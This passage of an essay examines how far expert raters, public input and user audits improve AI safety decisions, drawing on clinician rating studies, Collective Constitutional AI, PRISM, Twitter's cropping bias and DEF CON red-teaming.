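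Ten of the clinicians also scored 30 conversations themselves. Three clinicians scored each conversation, without seeing one another's answers. Mock and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.55, even though the clinicians had discussed the rules at length. For example, they found it hard to agree on when a chatbot should ask about risk and when asking would only introduce a new worry.

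### Psychiatrists who disagreed

Agreement was much lower in a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four AI models had written to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, after practising together for 90 minutes. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

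ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Identical ratings would give an ICC of 1, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' ICC was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the separate qualities.

The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a reply was clear enough about the limits of AI. One gave 92% of the replies a 2, because hardly any reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding danger first, one cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and one stressed the user's culture and circumstances. One of them said there is no objective test, like a blood test, for a good response.

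Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a finding about psychiatry rather than an error in measurement. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, a developer may train a model on the average of 3, which is neither psychiatrist's opinion. They doubt more practice would help, since psychiatrists who discuss their ratings for long enough may simply start to conform.

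Some of the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The paper stresses that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but its figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations. Disagreement about suicide and self-harm was also only 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale than disagreement about attention disorders, the topic with the least. The paper describes a 5 on the harm scale as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist thought the replies were dangerous.

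The ICC also counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. It falls if one psychiatrist scores every reply a point lower than a colleague does, even though they rank the replies identically. In training from human feedback, raters often choose the better of two answers, and these two psychiatrists would always make the same choice. Jafari and colleagues did not test how often their psychiatrists would disagree on such choices.

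### Whether disagreement is noise

Clinicians agree more when the rules are specific. The mental health care company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on what they were rating. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues then trained six clinicians and gave them a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. Even so, in about 5% of comparisons between two clinicians, one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other as potentially very harmful.

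*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports much lower agreement among 27 clinicians who rated how concerning a chatbot's individual replies were.

| Study | Experts | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 replies, on five-point scales | ICC 0.27 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* | 27 clinicians | Individual replies (488 ratings) | ICC 0.31 |
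| Mock and colleagues | 10 clinicians | 30 conversations, with 22 rules | alpha 0.55 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians | 90 conversations, with a 30-item form | alpha 0.77 |

The studies used different measures and materials, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The clinicians with the highest agreement also all worked for Spring Health and received feedback between batches, so they may have learned the company's standard. A specific form can also hide a disagreement without resolving it. If a form asks whether the chatbot said it was an AI, the three psychiatrists would probably give the same answer while still disagreeing about whether it should have said so, which the people who write the form decide for everyone who uses it.

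The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Some doctors were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out important information, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which medicine had no clear answer. Better-written scenarios should therefore remove some disagreement, but ambiguity and missing information explained only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement.

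The simplest way to find out how much disagreement is noise would be to have the same experts rate the same replies again a few weeks later. Neither Jafari and colleagues nor HealthBench did this. If psychiatrists contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, most of the disagreement is noise, and averaging more ratings will help. The reliability of an average of *k* raters is

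k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the ICC for one rater. With an ICC of 0.27, three raters give a reliability of 0.53 and ten give 0.79. For the question about the limits of AI, where the ICC was 0.09, reaching 0.75 would take about 32 psychiatrists.

But if each psychiatrist is consistent over time, adding more psychiatrists only makes the compromise between their incompatible standards more stable. A developer would then do better to choose one standard and explain the choice. Jafari and colleagues also suggest that on the topics where experts disagree most, a chatbot should behave more cautiously or a person should step in.

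Replacing the experts with an AI judge doesn't avoid the problem. In the study of 27 clinicians, two clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.41, while the correlation between a clinician and an AI judge was 0.49. If the clinicians differ only by chance, a perfect measure of their shared view would have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with any one clinician. The AI judge fell well short of that, even though its ratings were closer to a clinician's than another clinician's were. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, AI judges missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians rated as potentially very harmful.

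### The public as a source of values

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public about questions on which clinicians have no special authority, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in politics. They used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model evaluates possible answers against a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write such a list.

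Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything the training couldn't achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by

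group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement with 95% support in A and 70% in B has 87% support overall, but it scores 0.67 and fails. If support were 87% in both groups, the statement would score 0.76 and pass. The score therefore protects the smaller group from being outvoted.

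*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The objection is fair when people are too few to form their own voting group. If ten of the 1,002 participants used screen readers and all ten rejected a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still pass easily.

The process lost other information. It excluded statements that divided the two groups, although developers may need guidance most on those. The researchers merged similar statements, so the list didn't show how often people had raised an idea. They also chose the cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list. Participants never said which principle should take priority when two conflict, which left that decision to the model.

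Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's list and one with the company's. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models scored about equally on knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

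These differences fit the public's list, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. The participants did have some influence on a product. Anthropic said when it released its Claude 3 models in 2024 that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

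*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) publishes public input as individual opinions, without combining them into rules. The project recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that matched the British and American populations. They described their backgrounds and what they wanted from an AI, then talked to a range of models and rated the answers. A code links each rating to the participant's profile.

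Because of that link, other researchers can find out whom an average disadvantages. Suppose 80% of users rate model A at 70 out of 100 and model B at 65, while the other 20% rate A at 30 and B at 60. Model A averages 62 and B averages 64. A company that sampled only the majority would choose A, and with unlinked ratings it could not find out why some people disliked it. PRISM doesn't settle how much weight each group should have, and somebody has to decide that before the ratings can be used to train a model.

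### Users who find what developers missed

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photo previews seemed to show white faces more often than Black ones. They tested it by posting long images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before release and found no evidence of it. After a larger analysis, the company reported in 2021 that the crops differed from an even split by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. Shortly before publishing these figures, it stopped cropping most photographs in its phone apps.

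This is one of the clearest cases of users improving a decision. They found a problem that the company's own test had missed, and the company changed the product. But people shared the most striking examples, so nobody could have worked out the 4% from them. Measuring it took a systematic test with thousands of images, which needed no participants.

Twitter later offered prizes for finding other biases in the same software. The winner, a graduate student, used computer-generated faces to show that the software favored people who looked young, slim and light-skinned. Another entrant found that it favored text in the Latin alphabet over Arabic script. The "users" who find problems are often experts in something. The winning entry depended mostly on technical skill, while the Arabic finding depended on knowing how people use another language online.

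WeAudit, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is meant to make this kind of search easier for people without technical skills. Users compare an image generator's pictures for two different prompts, discuss what they notice and write a report. The researchers tested it with users over three weeks, then interviewed professional developers about whether they could act on such reports. The interviews were a sensible check, because a report that "the pictures look wrong" gives a developer little to fix. But a developer's opinion that a report is useful is weaker evidence than a change to the product in response to it.

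Public red-teaming exercises involve many more people for a much shorter time. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people attacked models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions, producing more than 17,000 conversations. They earned points for making a model do something it shouldn't. One student persuaded a model that 9 + 10 = 21, a real failure that posed little danger to anyone. The success rate measures how well volunteers do with a time limit and points to win, so it can't measure how often ordinary users come to harm.

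Two separate searches can at least give some idea of how much remains undiscovered. If users find *a* problems, experts find *b*, and *c* of the problems are on both lists, the estimated total is

a × b / c

If users find 40 problems, experts find 30, and 12 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 100. The two groups have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain. The method, which ecologists also use to count fish, assumes that all problems are equally easy to find. Some are much harder, so the true total is probably higher. A smaller overlap between the lists would suggest that the users had added more, and would be a reason to keep asking them.

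### Involvement for show

Participation can also make a product look safer or more democratic than it is. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and two colleagues warned the machine learning community against "participation-washing". They were concerned that companies exploit participants, for instance by using their work without recognition, or by consulting them briefly while still making all the decisions. In research, Bo and colleagues worry that human-washing will spread if conferences start requiring studies with people as a checklist item.

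Participation-washing is mainly unfair to participants, while human-washing misleads readers because human subjects make a study look more valid than it is. A study can involve one without the other. For example, a company might pay clinicians well and treat them with respect, then advertise a chatbot as "clinician-tested" even though the clinicians saw only 30 conversations and disagreed about many of them.

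Researchers can answer both criticisms by publishing what participants decided and what happened to their contributions. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and the code they used to create the list of principles, so a critic can repeat the analysis with a different cut-off. Mock and colleagues report how much their clinicians disagreed. These disclosures don't prove that participants had much influence, but they let outsiders check. The public project at Anthropic was not merely for show, since it changed at least one principle in a product, but calling that product publicly governed would overstate the public's role.

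### From one group to a general-purpose model

Local knowledge may be correct and still not apply elsewhere. The clinicians behind *SAFE-Teen* work in the United States, and the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues trained there. One of those psychiatrists stressed that advice suited to one community may be completely wrong for another. Sloane and her colleagues make the broader criticism that people in machine learning expect solutions to work at any scale, whatever the context.

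Jafari and colleagues explain why this is especially difficult for a general-purpose chatbot. It can't know whether its next user is in acute danger or idly curious about ways to relax, so any single approach will be wrong for some users. A crisis line can choose experts whose approach suits its callers. Experts may also agree less about one model than another. The three psychiatrists differed more about how clearly GPT-5 stated its limits than they did about the other models.

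One reply is that a chatbot can adapt if it is given the context. The standing instruction in *SAFE-Teen* gave that context crudely, and it helped every chatbot. But it worked much better for behaviour it explicitly discouraged, such as fostering dependence, than for recognising indirect signs of danger. Recognising those signs takes a clinician's skill, which a chatbot doesn't gain from being told who the user is.

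Knowledge of how a failure happens may transfer better than a rule about the right answer. The clinicians knew that teenagers often refuse help, so they wrote versions of the scenarios in which the teenager refuses it. Without the instruction, refusal raised the failure rate on emotional dependence for 17 of the 18 chatbots, and by 17.6 percentage points on average. Such a consistent pattern probably reflects something the chatbots have in common. We don't know whether real teenagers, or teenagers outside the United States, would produce the same pattern. Clinicians in Kenya or India could rewrite the scenarios for their own patients, and researchers could test whether the pattern holds.

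### What participation costs the participants

People who grade a chatbot's replies to suicidal users spend hours reading about suicide. Bentley and colleagues gave their raters access to mental health support, but a member of the public who looks for harmful output at home has no such support. Members of a small community may also get the same request from one research team after another and see nothing change.

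Ajmani and colleagues describe a less visible harm that can occur when researchers translate what participants tell them into the vocabulary of their field. A poor translation can suggest that people are worth observing but can't be trusted to interpret their own lives. Some participants also face testimonial injustice, meaning that listeners believe them less because of prejudice, as when doctors discount women's reports of pain. This damages the research too, because a team that discounts warnings from the people affected loses its best chance of learning about a problem early.

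Researchers can pay participants, limit the demands on them and let them correct the findings before publication. These measures make research slower and more expensive. So if a developer could find the same problem with an automated test, asking vulnerable people to relive it would be hard to justify.

### Showing that a decision improved

Participation can't show how often a harm occurs, as the Twitter case illustrates, and it is a poor way to forecast the effects of unfamiliar systems. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI because a pilot without that filter produced unusable data. People who can't picture a chatbot can hardly predict how they would live with a far more capable system. They can say what they would want from it, but they may change their minds once they have used it.

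A developer could test whether participation improves safety decisions by giving two teams the same budget and the same unreleased model. One team would work with users and domain experts, while the other would rely on automatic tests and its own staff. Each would submit a list of problems and proposed safeguards in the same format. The people deciding on the release would judge the proposals without knowing which team had written them, and record what they changed as a result. After release, independent researchers would check which predicted problems had occurred and which serious ones both teams had missed.

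The result of a single comparison of this kind could easily come from luck or one talented tester, so the developer would have to repeat it over several releases. If the team with participants kept finding serious problems that the other team missed, and the developer fixed them, the extra cost would be easy to justify. If both teams found nearly the same problems each time, the developer could save participants for the questions about values that no automatic test can answer.
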